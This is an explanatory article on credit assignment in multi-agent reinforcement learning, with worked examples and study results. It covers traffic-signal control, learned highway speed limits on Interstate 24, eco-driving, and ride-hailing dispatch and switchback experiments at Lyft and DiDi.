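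One solution is to use an engineer's knowledge of the system in training. An analytical model describes an efficient state, such as a balanced load across servers, and each agent's training signal includes whether its action moves the system towards that state. In simulated cloud scheduling with ten agents, this method scored better than a standard method with a team reward (−9.7 compared with −29.4), although the two did about equally well with two agents. It also trained successfully with 1,500 agents. But someone must already have a model of efficient operation that points in the right direction, so the method loses part of the appeal of training on a result alone.

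### Adding up the rewards nearby

If each agent has a local reward and affects only a few others, the designer can skip the counterfactual calculation and add up the rewards of the agents it affects. The policy gradient shows why this can work. Let r_j be the reward of agent j. In the gradient for agent i, this reward contributes

E[r_j ∇log π_i]

If agent i's action has no effect on r_j, this average is zero, for the same reason that a baseline term averages to zero, and including r_j only adds noise to the gradient estimate. If the action does affect r_j, leaving r_j out biases the estimate by removing part of the true gradient.

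*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a version of the first point: leaving out the values of agents that an action can't affect reduces the variance of the gradient. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, deal with effects that fade with distance but never reach zero. Their method gives each agent information only from neighbours up to k steps away. The resulting policies come close to a point where small changes no longer improve the system-wide reward, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially as k grows.

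A small calculation shows how the two kinds of error compare. Suppose switching to a new timing plan raises the score at a light's own junction by 1 point but lowers it by 0.1 at each of four neighbours, so the true gain is 0.6. Each junction's score again varies independently by 1 point from run to run. The expected squared error of the estimated gain is the squared bias plus the variance:

| Rewards added up | Squared bias | Error after 20 trials of each plan | Error after 200 trials of each plan |
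|---|---|---|---|
| Own junction | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Own junction and four neighbours | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| All 196 junctions | 0 | 19.6 | 1.96 |

The local reward is best after 20 trials and the neighbourhood reward after 200. The team reward is far behind both times. Zhao and Li conclude from their proof that the error is lowest when the sum includes exactly the agents that the action affects. The rule is sensible when the effects are strong, but the 20-trial column is an exception because the harm to the neighbours is small compared with the noise.

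Zhao and Li's two main experiments fall at opposite ends of this trade-off. The first is a game with one-way external costs, in which 20 agents stand in a ring. A tempting action benefits the agent that takes it but harms the next two agents, and none of the harm comes back to that agent. With local rewards, all the agents took the tempting action, which led to a tragedy of the commons with a total score of −159. When each agent's reward also included the rewards of at least its nearest neighbours, the total was +158. Both scores are averages over five random seeds, and results varied very little between seeds.

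Here the local reward is biased enough to make the worse action look better, and more training only reinforces the wrong choice. Counting the harm to just one of the two victims was enough to reverse the ranking, much as a partial road charge can achieve most of the possible gain. The team reward also led to the good outcome, because the noise from 20 agents is manageable.

In three other games, the agents suffered some of the harm they caused. When they crowded onto a resource, for example, their own share shrank too. Local rewards or very small neighbourhoods worked best in these games, and larger neighbourhoods did about the same or slightly worse.

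In the second main experiment, the Manhattan simulation, the 196 signals barely learned from the team reward. The table shows the local reward and the two neighbourhood sizes separately, along with the standard deviation across the three random seeds.

| Rewards included for each signal | Mean wait (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Own junction | 298 | 47 |
| Junctions up to one step away | 276 | 58 |
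| Junctions up to two steps away | 259 | 45 |
| All 196 junctions (team reward) | 969 | 49 |

The team reward did poorly because it was noisy. The local reward did fairly well because a traffic signal that handles its traffic badly usually lengthens its own queue, so ignoring the neighbours causes only a small bias. In the ring game, however, bias decided the result and the noise was modest. Both results follow from the same trade-off between bias and noise, and neither shows that local or team rewards are better in general.

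Zhao and Li also tested treating the whole city as one agent. Their learning algorithm, PPO, limits how far a policy can move in one update by using the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. When one agent controls every light, PPO multiplies 196 of these ratios together. If the ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.05, their product has a variance of about 14,000. In the Manhattan simulation, this version gave mean waits of about 950 seconds even when the rewards were local. Zhao and Li therefore recommend adding up rewards across neighbouring agents but keeping a separate ratio for each agent.

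The gap between the team reward and the others is much too large to be chance. The differences among the other three could be chance, since even 298 and 259 seconds are less than one standard deviation apart, with only three seeds each. A separate set of runs gave 301 seconds for the local reward and 286 for the one-step neighbourhood, a difference in the same direction but just as uncertain. All the runs used a single road network, a regular grid of 28 by 7 junctions. A neighbourhood reward should have a larger advantage on a network where queues often block the junctions behind them.

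## City traffic: local and network-wide rewards in simulation and on the road

Traffic engineers usually want to cut travel time, but they seldom train a signal controller on it directly, because it is known only after a trip ends and is hard to attribute to any one light.

The late arrival of the score is the easier problem to solve. Suppose three vehicles cross a network in 60, 90 and 150 seconds, or 300 seconds in all. Counting the vehicles on the road once a second and adding up the counts also gives 300, because each vehicle appears in one count for every second of its trip. In general, if N(t) is the number of vehicles in the network at time t and the counts are Δt apart,

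total travel time = Σ N(t) × Δt

A controller that loses a point for every vehicle present at every count therefore ends up with a total score of minus the total travel time, and it loses the points immediately. By the same argument, counting only stopped vehicles gives the total waiting time, so queue length is a sensible substitute.

The substitute is imperfect because a queue count misses vehicles that crawl without stopping, and because most learners discount later rewards. Rezaali and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.95 for each further decision, so a queue that forms 20 decisions later counts for 36% of its size.

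Measuring each light's contribution is harder, because vehicle counts summed over time equal total travel time only if they cover the whole network. If a light releases five vehicles and they stop again at the next junction, its own queue is five shorter but the city's total is unchanged. Counting every vehicle in the city corrects this, but each light's score then depends mostly on what the other lights did.

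### Four substitutes for travel time

Four systems from 2025 and 2026 make different compromises between a reward that covers the whole network and one that a single traffic light can learn from.

In *CoordLight*, each traffic light loses points for queues on both its incoming and outgoing lanes. The outgoing lanes lead to the neighbouring junctions, so letting five vehicles through improves the light's score only if they keep moving instead of joining the next queue.

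Rezaali and colleagues tested two versions of their mix of local and wider rewards. The neighbour version gives a weight of 0.7 to a light's own queue and 0.3 to the queues at adjacent junctions. The region version bases half the reward on the light's own queue and half on conditions across its region, including the average queue, the share of approaches with more than 15 stopped vehicles, and the share of lights showing yellow.

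*HALO* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) added targets for the whole network. One neural network forecasts the total queue and total waiting time, and the system sets targets slightly below the forecasts. For example, if the forecast is a total queue of 3,000 vehicles and the target is 2,900, an actual queue of 2,950 brings a penalty proportional to the excess of 50, and a queue of 2,850 brings none. The targets become harder as the lights improve, because the forecast queues and waiting times fall. In the published equations, each light trains on a form of team reward, the sum of all the lights' local rewards minus this penalty. The lights also receive a compact summary of traffic across the city.

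*HONEST-CAV* uses a plainer team reward, the average over all junctions of vehicles passed minus 12 times the queue.

| System | Simulated network | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoordLight* | New York, 196 signals | Mean travel time | 748 s | 772 s for the best earlier learned controller tested; 1,507 s for fixed timing |
| Rezaali and colleagues, region version | Grid, 21 signals, heaviest traffic | Mean waiting time | 76 s | 400 s for local rewards only; 91 s for a rule that extends green while vehicles keep arriving |
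| Zhu and colleagues | Manhattan, 2,668 signals, start of the peak | Mean travel time | 691 s | 732 s for the best earlier learned controller; 1,475 s for fixed timing |
| *HONEST-CAV*, signals only | Hangzhou, 16 signals | Mean idling time | 36.3 s | 47.1 s for local rewards; 49.8 s for timing set from past traffic counts |

All four improved on their baselines, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reward. *CoordLight*, for example, also has a new learning algorithm and gives each light better information about approaching vehicles. In its travel times, a vehicle still on the road at the end of the simulated hour counts as finishing at that moment, which probably makes the worst controllers look better than they are.

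The evidence from *HALO* is stronger for large networks than for small ones. On a network of eight signals in Cologne, its method was slightly slower than the best earlier one (90.8 seconds compared with 88.6). In Manhattan, its advantage was 5.7% at the start of the peak and 6.8% in holiday traffic. In bad weather, the advantage was only 1.8%, or 17 seconds, about the same as each method's standard deviation.

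Zhao and Li's 196 signals barely learned from a team reward, yet *HALO* works with 2,668. This may be because the forecasts and the city-wide summary also guided Zhu and colleagues' signals. Removing all of this guidance hurt learning more than any other change they tried, but they report the effect on reward, not on travel time.

*HONEST-CAV* comes closest to comparing a local reward with a shared one. Both controllers used reinforcement learning on the same 16 junctions, but the shared-reward version also used value decomposition to help with credit assignment. Local rewards cut idling by 5.5% from the baseline, and the shared reward cut it by 27%. Average speed differed much less, at 8.51 metres per second with local rewards and 8.72 with the shared reward, so each kilometre took about 2.4% less time with the shared reward.

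The same experiment also shows why the training reward should not be the final measure. When 60% of the vehicles were automated cars that adjusted their speed to the lights, idling fell further, to 27 seconds, and average speed rose to 8.84 metres per second. But the training reward fell, so choosing between the two systems by reward would have meant choosing the worse one. The researchers attribute the lower reward to smoother traffic, which increased the measured queues and reduced the number of vehicles passing in each cycle.

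### The best reach depends on the traffic

Rezaali and colleagues tested their controllers at several levels of traffic. The table gives the mean waiting time in seconds over ten runs. The "rule" extends a green light while vehicles keep arriving.

| Traffic | Own queue only | Own and adjacent queues | Own queue and region | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the light patterns | 35.7 | 28.3 | 38.4 | 34.3 |
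| Heavy, 18,000 vehicles | 66.9 | 67.6 | 65.4 | 76.1 |
| Heaviest, 19,800 vehicles | 400.4 | 95.5 | 76.0 | 91.3 |

In light traffic, a queue rarely affects more than the next junction, and a regional average provides little information for controlling any one traffic light. The region version did worse there than both local rewards and the rule. In the heaviest traffic, queues spread from one junction to the next, and the region version did best.

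With 18,000 vehicles, average waits under the local and regional controllers differed by only 1.5 seconds. With 10% more vehicles, the average wait under the local controllers rose sharply to 400 seconds, with a standard deviation of 214, so some runs were far worse than others. This fits the earlier argument that local rewards are least reliable in severe congestion, but the threshold is surprisingly sharp.

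Besides having a different reward, the regional controllers observed regional traffic, and the lights in each region shared one neural network, while each light in the local version trained its own. The local version's breakdown therefore can't be attributed to its reward alone. Another version shared networks within regions but kept purely local observations and rewards, and it averaged 94 seconds in the heaviest traffic. This suggests that much of the improvement over the local version came from sharing the network, and that the regional observations and reward accounted for the further drop to 76 seconds.

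### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is a local rule that requires no training and comes with a guarantee for the whole network. A movement's pressure is the queue waiting to make it minus the queue on the road it leads to. The light adds up the pressures of the movements in each phase, giving more weight to movements that can discharge vehicles faster, and gives the green to the phase with the highest total.

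Suppose a junction has a north–south phase and an east–west phase, each with one movement and the same discharge rate.

| Phase | Queue before the junction | Queue after the junction | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| East–west | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A rule that serves the longest queue gives the green light to north–south traffic, but max-pressure control gives it to east–west traffic because the north–south vehicles would mostly join another queue.

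The engineer Pravin Varaiya proved the guarantee in *Max Pressure Control of a Network of Signalized Intersections* (2013). If some way of running the lights can serve the demand with a little capacity to spare, max-pressure control will keep the average queues from growing without limit. Controlling each light requires no data on the level of demand or on traffic beyond the roads next to it.

The proof follows the sum of the squares of all the queues in the network. When one vehicle moves from a queue of a vehicles to a queue of b, this sum changes by

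(a − 1)² + (b + 1)² − a² − b² = −2(a − b) + 2

Moving one north–south vehicle in the example lowers the sum by 2, and moving one east–west vehicle lowers it by 12. The phase with the highest pressure lowers the sum fastest.

Every movement belongs to exactly one junction, so the total reduction is a sum with one term for each junction, and each light can maximize its own term independently. When queues are long, the plan with spare capacity would lower the sum of squares on average. Max-pressure control lowers the sum by at least as much, apart from a constant that is negligible when queues are long, so it also shrinks long queues on average.

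Unlike most local rewards, the pressure already includes the effect on the next road, and the theorem shows that this is enough for stability.

But stable queues need not be short ones, and the theorem doesn't say that max-pressure control minimises travel time. It also relies on several assumptions:

- Traffic demand has a steady average, and so do the shares of vehicles turning each way.
- Each movement has its own queue, so vehicles waiting to turn left don't block those going straight on.
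- Every road can hold any number of vehicles.

The last assumption fails in severe congestion. Suppose the road that the north–south phase feeds can hold only ten vehicles and is full, and the queue before the junction has grown to 20. The pressure is 20 − 10 = 10, which exceeds the 7 for east–west. The light turns green for north–south traffic, but those vehicles cannot move. Their queue keeps growing, which raises the pressure, so the light may stay green for the blocked road while the east–west vehicles wait.

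Some later versions of the rule compare how full the roads are. If the approach roads can hold 40 vehicles each and the exit roads can hold ten each, the north–south pressure becomes 20/40 − 10/10 = −0.5 and the east–west pressure becomes 8/40 − 1/10 = 0.1, so the light turns green for east–west traffic. This avoids wasting the green light on traffic whose exit road is full, but it can't create space on a road that is full because of a blockage further on.

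Max-pressure control has a mixed record in simulation. In *CoordLight*'s New York tests, mean travel time was 1,507 seconds with fixed timing, 1,180 with max-pressure control and 748 with the learned controller. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on a network in Ingolstadt, max-pressure control did worse than fixed timing, at 375 seconds compared with 319. Braun tested fixed timing, max-pressure control and a longest-queue rule in five simulated German cities. Throughput was highest with max-pressure control in Karlsruhe, with the longest-queue rule in Mannheim, and with fixed timing in Stuttgart, Heidelberg and Freiburg.

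### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

Most of the evidence for learned traffic control comes from simulators, but since March 2024 one system has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24, a busy highway near Nashville (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning...*). The signs hang from 67 gantries about half a mile apart. Each gantry is an agent that chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds. The system made 34,032,683 of these decisions in its first six months.

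The reward has three terms. A gantry loses points for posting a high speed limit in congested traffic. It gains points for helping to step the limits down smoothly before a jam and for posting a high limit when traffic allows. Each gantry maximises its own reward, which includes neither crashes nor travel time.

To coordinate the gantries, the policy sets their signs in order, starting with the gantry furthest along the road, and uses each choice as an input for the gantry behind. The researchers trained eight gantries on a simulated seven-mile stretch and gave the same policy to all 67 gantries. They assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind.

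Ordinary code restricts the speed limits the policy can post. No limit can be more than 10 miles per hour above the next one along the road, so that drivers never face a sudden drop. The code also enforces the legal maximum, removes isolated jumps in the limits, and keeps the posted limit close to the actual speed of traffic.

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's choices went uncorrected up to 98% of the time, a figure for westbound gantries with the usual maximum of 70. Across all gantries, including those with lower maximums, the share was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. At peak hours, the eastbound share was 87% even excluding the gantries with lower maximums, mainly because the check on traffic speed intervened more often. The peak-hour figure is more informative because a policy that posts 70 on an empty road at night will rarely need correcting.

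The speed check also restricts what the system could achieve. Operators wanted speed limits they could easily explain to motorists, even if this ruled out more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves. Because the posted limits have to follow the speed of traffic, operators can't use them to tell drivers to hold a steady speed through a wave, as the controlled car on the ring road did.

### What the highway system improved

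The best evidence is on how reliably the signs warned drivers of slow traffic. Whenever traffic between two gantries fell below 30 miles per hour, the sign before that stretch should have shown 30. Zhang and colleagues used roadside cameras to check whether it did, over 15 weekday mornings on a four-mile section. The learned system gave the right warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the rule-based program that had previously set the limits. False alarms made up 1.6% of the learned system's warnings and 1.7% of the rule-based program's.

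The older program ran in the background during this test without controlling the signs, so both programs could be compared on the same traffic. But this comparison can't show how drivers would have behaved under the older program's limits. The learned system also reacted faster to unexpected congestion, taking under a minute on average compared with 2.15 minutes for the older program.

The crash data are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before variable limits began in June 2023 with the year after.

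| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When limits were, or would have been, lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. In the first two rows combined, crashes barely changed, from 42.0 a month to 42.3, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

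A fall from 18.4 to 15.8 crashes a month means about 190 a year instead of 221, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier incident, fell from about 86 a year to 43, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. But the drop may still have causes other than the signs, since the comparison doesn't include a similar road without them.

Even a real effect would be weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the older program set the limits for most of the "after" year and the learned policy took over only in March 2024. The researchers pooled the two periods and call the results preliminary. They didn't evaluate travel time, so it is still unclear whether the system makes journeys faster.

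### A hundred cars in ordinary traffic

In November 2022, researchers had tested 100 automated cars on the same highway. The aim was to smooth traffic, as on the ring road, but the driving policy came from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, call this test the largest of its kind in the field.

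Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how they trained a controller for this highway. A simulated car followed recordings of real vehicles on Interstate 24, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. Its reward included

−c × (average energy use of the car and the 24 vehicles behind it)

where c sets the weight of this term. The car therefore bore part of the cost that its braking imposed on others. Further terms penalised hard acceleration and gaps that were too small or too large. Without a penalty on gaps, the car could have saved energy simply by stopping.

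With one controlled car in every 25 vehicles, average miles per gallon rose by more than 15% in traffic with many stop-and-go waves, which corresponds to burning at least 13% less fuel per mile. The larger gaps also let fewer vehicles through. When the simulation let other drivers change lanes and fill the gaps, throughput recovered but the waves were less smooth. Energy and throughput are both reasonable system-wide metrics, and the policy traded one for the other.

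The field test produced less certain numbers. In a later account, the researchers reported a trend of roughly 15–20% lower energy use around the controlled cars. They used a model to estimate the other drivers' fuel use from overhead camera recordings of how the vehicles moved, rather than measuring it directly.

The researchers compared vehicles at different distances behind the controlled cars, and the closer drivers appeared to use less fuel. This is encouraging, but those drivers may also have been in a different part of a traffic wave, and the test doesn't give a reliable figure for the whole highway. A stronger test would have switched the controllers on and off at random times and compared all the traffic on the road, much as Google later did with its routing experiment in ten cities.

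### Green Light and the problem of the baseline

Google's Green Light project uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how traffic moves through a junction with ordinary traffic lights. It then recommends changes to the existing timing plan, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. In October 2023, Google said the project was running at 70 junctions in 12 cities. From early figures, Google estimated up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower greenhouse gas emissions at the junctions.

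These are improvements over the city's previous plan. As in Toronto, that plan may be several years old and fit today's traffic so badly that almost any competent revision would help.

Suppose vehicles make 100 stops an hour at a junction under an old signal plan. An engineer with ordinary software could cut this to 75, and Green Light cuts it to 70. Green Light's plan produces 30% fewer stops than the old plan, but under 7% fewer than the engineer's. The 30% is the city's benefit from replacing the old plan, and Green Light may be a cheap way to get it, since it needs no new sensors. Only the comparison with the engineer's plan is evidence that Google's method is better than the usual one.

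A count of stops at the treated junctions, like any local measure, can miss effects elsewhere. A driver who passes one light without stopping may have to stop at the next. To rule this out, a study would have to count stops over whole journeys, or at least at the surrounding junctions.

### Eco-driving at 6,011 intersections

Cars can also reduce emissions by adjusting their speed as they approach a light, so that they arrive on green instead of braking and accelerating. Vindula Jayawardana and colleagues simulated this in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024), using reinforcement learning to control cars in a million traffic scenarios at 6,011 signalised intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. In the simulations, carbon emissions at the intersections fell by 11–22%.

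The researchers couldn't train on three whole cities at once, so they split the road networks into separate intersections. This risks saving fuel at one intersection while adding emissions at another. A car that approaches slowly may save fuel but prevent the vehicles behind it from getting through on green, so the queue grows back towards the previous intersection.

The estimated savings are for driving that lowers emissions without reducing the number of vehicles that get through each intersection. If no intersection passes fewer vehicles than before, none should develop a longer queue that spreads to its neighbours. This constraint is a sensible way to limit harm to neighbouring intersections without simulating them all together, but it doesn't capture every interaction, because vehicles may still reach the next light at a different point in its cycle.

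If only 10% of cars drove this way, they would achieve 25–50% of the total reduction, since a car that slows smoothly makes those behind it do the same. About 70% of the benefit came from 20% of the intersections. A city could start with those, but which intersections were in that 20% changed considerably with the share of cars taking part.

### How far to trust the simulated gains

Before using a simulator to predict results on real roads, researchers have to calibrate it by adjusting its demand, driver behaviour and other settings until the simulated traffic resembles observed traffic. Matching ordinary traffic is necessary but may not be enough, because a new controller changes the traffic and the simulator then has to predict conditions that no one has observed.

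Errors in estimating demand can matter a great deal. In Rezaali and colleagues' simulations, the difference between local and regional control grew from 1.5 seconds to more than five minutes when the number of vehicles rose by 10%. A city that calibrated that simulator with 10% too few vehicles would conclude that the two controllers were about equally good.

Driver behaviour is another source of error, as the misplaced vehicles in Zheng and colleagues' simulations showed. Lichtlé and colleagues avoided part of this problem by replaying real trajectories at the front of their simulated line of cars. But the simulated drivers behind still followed a formula, and the researchers had chosen its settings so that waves would grow at low speeds.

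Simulated roads are also simpler than real ones. The New York network in *CoordLight* is a regular grid in which every junction has the same layout. Zhu and colleagues built their Manhattan traffic from taxi trips, and they assume that data from the whole city arrive reliably. Braun removed some of the signals from a simulated grid and found that a policy trained with signals at every junction did worse relative to max-pressure control when only half or a quarter of the junctions had them.

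Poor measurements can make a controller look better than it is, even on a real road. Zhang and colleagues found that 98.0% of the Interstate 24 warnings appeared correct when judged with the same radar data the system used to make them, but only 88.6% did when judged with more detailed camera data. Because the radar data were averages, both the controller and the radar-based evaluation missed brief slowdowns.

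On the highway, a policy trained on eight simulated gantries ran on 67 real ones and warned drivers better than the older program did. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy tolerated the mismatch between simulated and real traffic data. But the task was fairly forgiving, with five possible actions and several checks to correct the policy's mistakes.

Simulated differences of 2–7% between learned controllers are therefore too small to predict which would work best in a particular city. Larger differences, such as the halving of travel time in Manhattan compared with fixed timing, are more likely to predict which controller is better, though the size of the gain could be quite different on real streets. A city could measure the actual gain by alternating the old and new controllers over several months and timing whole journeys, including those on the surrounding roads.

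## Ride-hailing dispatch: gains for a whole market and how they are measured

Ride-hailing companies such as Lyft and DiDi decide which driver picks up each rider. Each company makes this decision for its whole market in a city, so it can train on market-wide results and switch everybody back and forth between matching methods. Both have done this and published the results.

Sending each rider the nearest free driver can increase riders' total waiting time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), which describes Lyft's system, gives an example. At 6:00, Rider 1 requests a trip, three minutes from Driver A and two from Driver B. At 6:01, Rider 2 requests a trip, ten minutes from Driver A and five from Driver B.

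| Assignment | Pickup time for Rider 1 | Pickup time for Rider 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver first | 2 minutes (Driver B) | 10 minutes (Driver A) | 12 minutes |
| Best joint assignment | 3 minutes (Driver A) | 5 minutes (Driver B) | 8 minutes |

The joint assignment takes one minute longer for Rider 1 and five minutes less for Rider 2. Lyft can find it only if it learns about Rider 2 before Driver B has gone far. It therefore collects requests for a few seconds before matching them, which keeps Rider 1 waiting, and it can also reassign a driver who already has a rider.

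Long pickups also leave fewer drivers free. Suppose a city has 100 drivers and 240 requests an hour, and the average trip takes 15 minutes. If a pickup takes 5 minutes, each request occupies a driver for 20 minutes, so 80 drivers are busy at any time and 20 are free. If a pickup takes 10 minutes, all 100 are busy. The next driver to become free is then likely to be far from the next rider, which keeps pickups long. Economists call this a "wild goose chase". A platform can escape it by refusing some distant requests or by waiting for a closer driver, though some riders then get no trip or a later one.

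### Matching a whole batch

Lyft repeats the same steps every few seconds:

1. Collect all the unmatched requests and available drivers.
2. Discard pairs that are not worth considering, to keep the problem small.
3. Give each remaining pair of rider i and driver j a weight, w_ij, for how good the match would be.
4. Find the assignment with the highest total weight.

Let a_ij be 1 if rider i gets driver j and 0 otherwise. The problem in step 4 is to

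maximise Σ w_ij a_ij

subject to Σ_i a_ij ≤ 1 for every driver j and Σ_j a_ij ≤ 1 for every rider i

so that nobody gets more than one match. If each weight in the example is 20 minus the pickup time, the nearest-driver assignment scores 18 + 10 = 28 and the joint assignment scores 17 + 15 = 32. With ten riders and ten drivers there are 3.6 million ways to pair everyone, but a standard procedure called the Hungarian method finds the best one without listing them.

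The best assignment for one batch can be a poor choice over several. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach...*, give the example of a rider who could be matched with a driver three miles away now or, a few batches later, with a driver half a mile away. They trained a system for DiDi that could leave riders and drivers unmatched until a later batch, and tested it in the company's simulator. In one test with about as many orders as drivers, the system completed 84% of orders with an average pickup distance of 1,306 metres, while exact matching in every batch completed 80% at 1,383 metres. The gain came from waiting, because without that option the system did about as well as exact matching, completing 80% at 1,390 metres.

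### What a driver will earn next

Lyft's system learns the weights. It estimates a value, V(s), which is the money that an average free driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value there is $225. The weight of a match is

w = r + (1 − p)(γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

where r is the expected fare, p is the probability of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip, s′ is the destination and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

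Suppose a free driver's current value is $215, and ignore discounting and cancellations. One rider wants a $20 trip downtown, where the driver can expect to earn another $205. A second rider wants a $26 trip to a distant suburb, where the driver can expect to earn another $190. The first match has a weight of 20 + 205 − 215 = 10 and the second 26 + 190 − 215 = 1, so the system favours the first trip despite its lower fare.

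While the service operates, the system also updates the estimate after each match. The downtown trip suggests that the driver's starting position was worth 20 + 205 = $225, so the system raises V(s) slightly from $215. When a driver gets no trip, the system lowers V(s) slightly every four seconds. In Miami, driver values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and were close to the previous week's again by the end of the week.

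Lyft's method estimates a value for each driver and uses those values to decide assignments for all drivers together. A single agent representing the whole market would have had to learn about an enormous number of possible assignments. With one value per driver, every trip provides a clear training signal, which avoids much of the credit assignment problem. The optimiser handles the competition for drivers within each batch.

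But V(s) is an average driver's income, which can differ from the benefit of adding one more driver. If Lyft sends twenty drivers to a neighbourhood that needs five, each match is still credited with the neighbourhood's full value, even though the drivers will take trips from each other. The estimate falls once they sit idle there, so the error corrects itself after a delay.

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a similar system at DiDi. It solves the matching problem every two seconds and updates the driver values every ten. Its weight for a pair is

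w = q [c₁ × fare + c₂ × (γV(s′) − V(s)) − c₃ × penalty]

where q is the probability that the trip is completed and the penalty can be the pickup distance. The system first rescales the three quantities to lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the coefficients by running a simulator. In one city, the best coefficient on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end. The researchers explain that the driver values are unreliable in the morning, before the system has seen many trips.

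| System | What the matching maximises | Other results the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Estimated long-term driver earnings | Unserved requests, rider cancellations, five-star ratings, company revenue |
| DiDi, 2022 | Fares and future driver income, minus a penalty, weighted by the chance of completion | Share of requests that drivers accept, share that end in a completed trip |

Lyft did not train on unserved requests or ratings, so an improvement in them suggests that higher driver earnings did not come at riders' expense on average.

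### Why an ordinary trial misleads

Technology companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. In a ride-hailing market, the two halves compete for the same drivers, so a change given to one half also affects the results for the other.

Suppose riders make 100 requests an hour and there are enough drivers for 80. A company tries a new method on half the riders, and the method happens to give their requests higher weights. Drivers serve 45 of the 50 treated riders and 35 of the 50 untreated ones. The trial shows a 29% improvement, but if every rider got the new method, drivers would still serve only 80.

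Comparing treated and untreated riders can also underestimate a benefit. Lyft's method moves drivers to better places, and an untreated rider can benefit from a well-placed driver as much as a treated one, so the comparison would miss that benefit. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a similar case on a job site. If half of the job seekers get a new feature, every employer receives applications from both halves, so the trial would show no effect on employers whatever the true effect was.

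### Switching the whole market back and forth

A switchback experiment avoids this interference by giving the whole market one method for a block of time, then the other. In a simplified version of Lyft's design, separate random draws for each region pick the method for the first hour, and the next hour uses the other one. The following week reverses the order, so each hour of the week is tested with both methods.

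The remaining problem is carry-over, where one block affects the results of the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) describes a market that alternates between sending the nearest driver and a method that keeps drivers where riders will soon need them. After a switch to the nearest-driver rule, drivers are already well placed, so the rule does unusually well. The forward-looking method then starts with badly placed drivers, and both effects make its measured advantage too small.

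Lyft found that most measures took two to three hours to settle after its new method came on. To see how much this can matter, suppose the whole gain comes from better driver positions, and the gap between the market's current state and its eventual one shrinks by 63% every hour. The market then completes about 92% of the adjustment in two and a half hours. With strict alternation, the experiment would find the following shares of the true gain:

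| Length of each block | Data discarded after each switch | Share of the true gain measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | None | 2% |
| 1 hour | None | 8% |
| 3 hours | None | 40% |
| 4 hours | First 2 hours | 89% |

An immediate gain, such as from better predicting which driver will accept a trip, would appear almost in full even in half-hour blocks. Carry-over between blocks can also exaggerate a gain. If a method serves more riders now by leaving drivers stranded in quiet areas, part of the harm occurs in the next block and counts against the other method.

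Lyft discarded data from just before and just after each switch. Hu and Wager show that discarding data from a suitable period after each switch, called a burn-in, makes it possible to halve the error by running the experiment a little over four times as long, whereas without a burn-in it can take eight times as long.

Longer blocks reduce carry-over but leave fewer blocks to compare, which makes the result noisier. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) tested this trade-off in simulations based on two ride-hailing datasets, each covering 40 days. Frequent switching gave more precise estimates when the new policy's effect was zero or 2%, but less frequent switching did better when it was 15%. Companies can also test for carry-over directly. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes tests of whether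 the policy used several blocks ago still affects current results. These tests give a lower bound on how long carry-over lasts.

### Results at Lyft and DiDi

Lyft ran its switchback experiment in all its markets in 2021. With the new method, the share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and the share of trips with five-star ratings rose by 1%. These changes are relative, so if 5% of requests had gone unserved before, 4.35% would go unserved now. Using internal models, Lyft estimated that the method brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, from millions of additional rides. Lyft provides hundreds of millions of rides a year, so the increase in rides is probably around 1%.

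The consistent direction of the results is encouraging, and Lyft adopted the method everywhere. But the published table has no margins of error, and the revenue figure depends on models that outsiders can't check.

DiDi tested its 2022 system for two weeks in five cities, switching every three hours between the new system and its usual short-sighted one.

| City | Calls in the test (millions) | Change in driver income | Change in completion rate |
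|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average, weighted by calls | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

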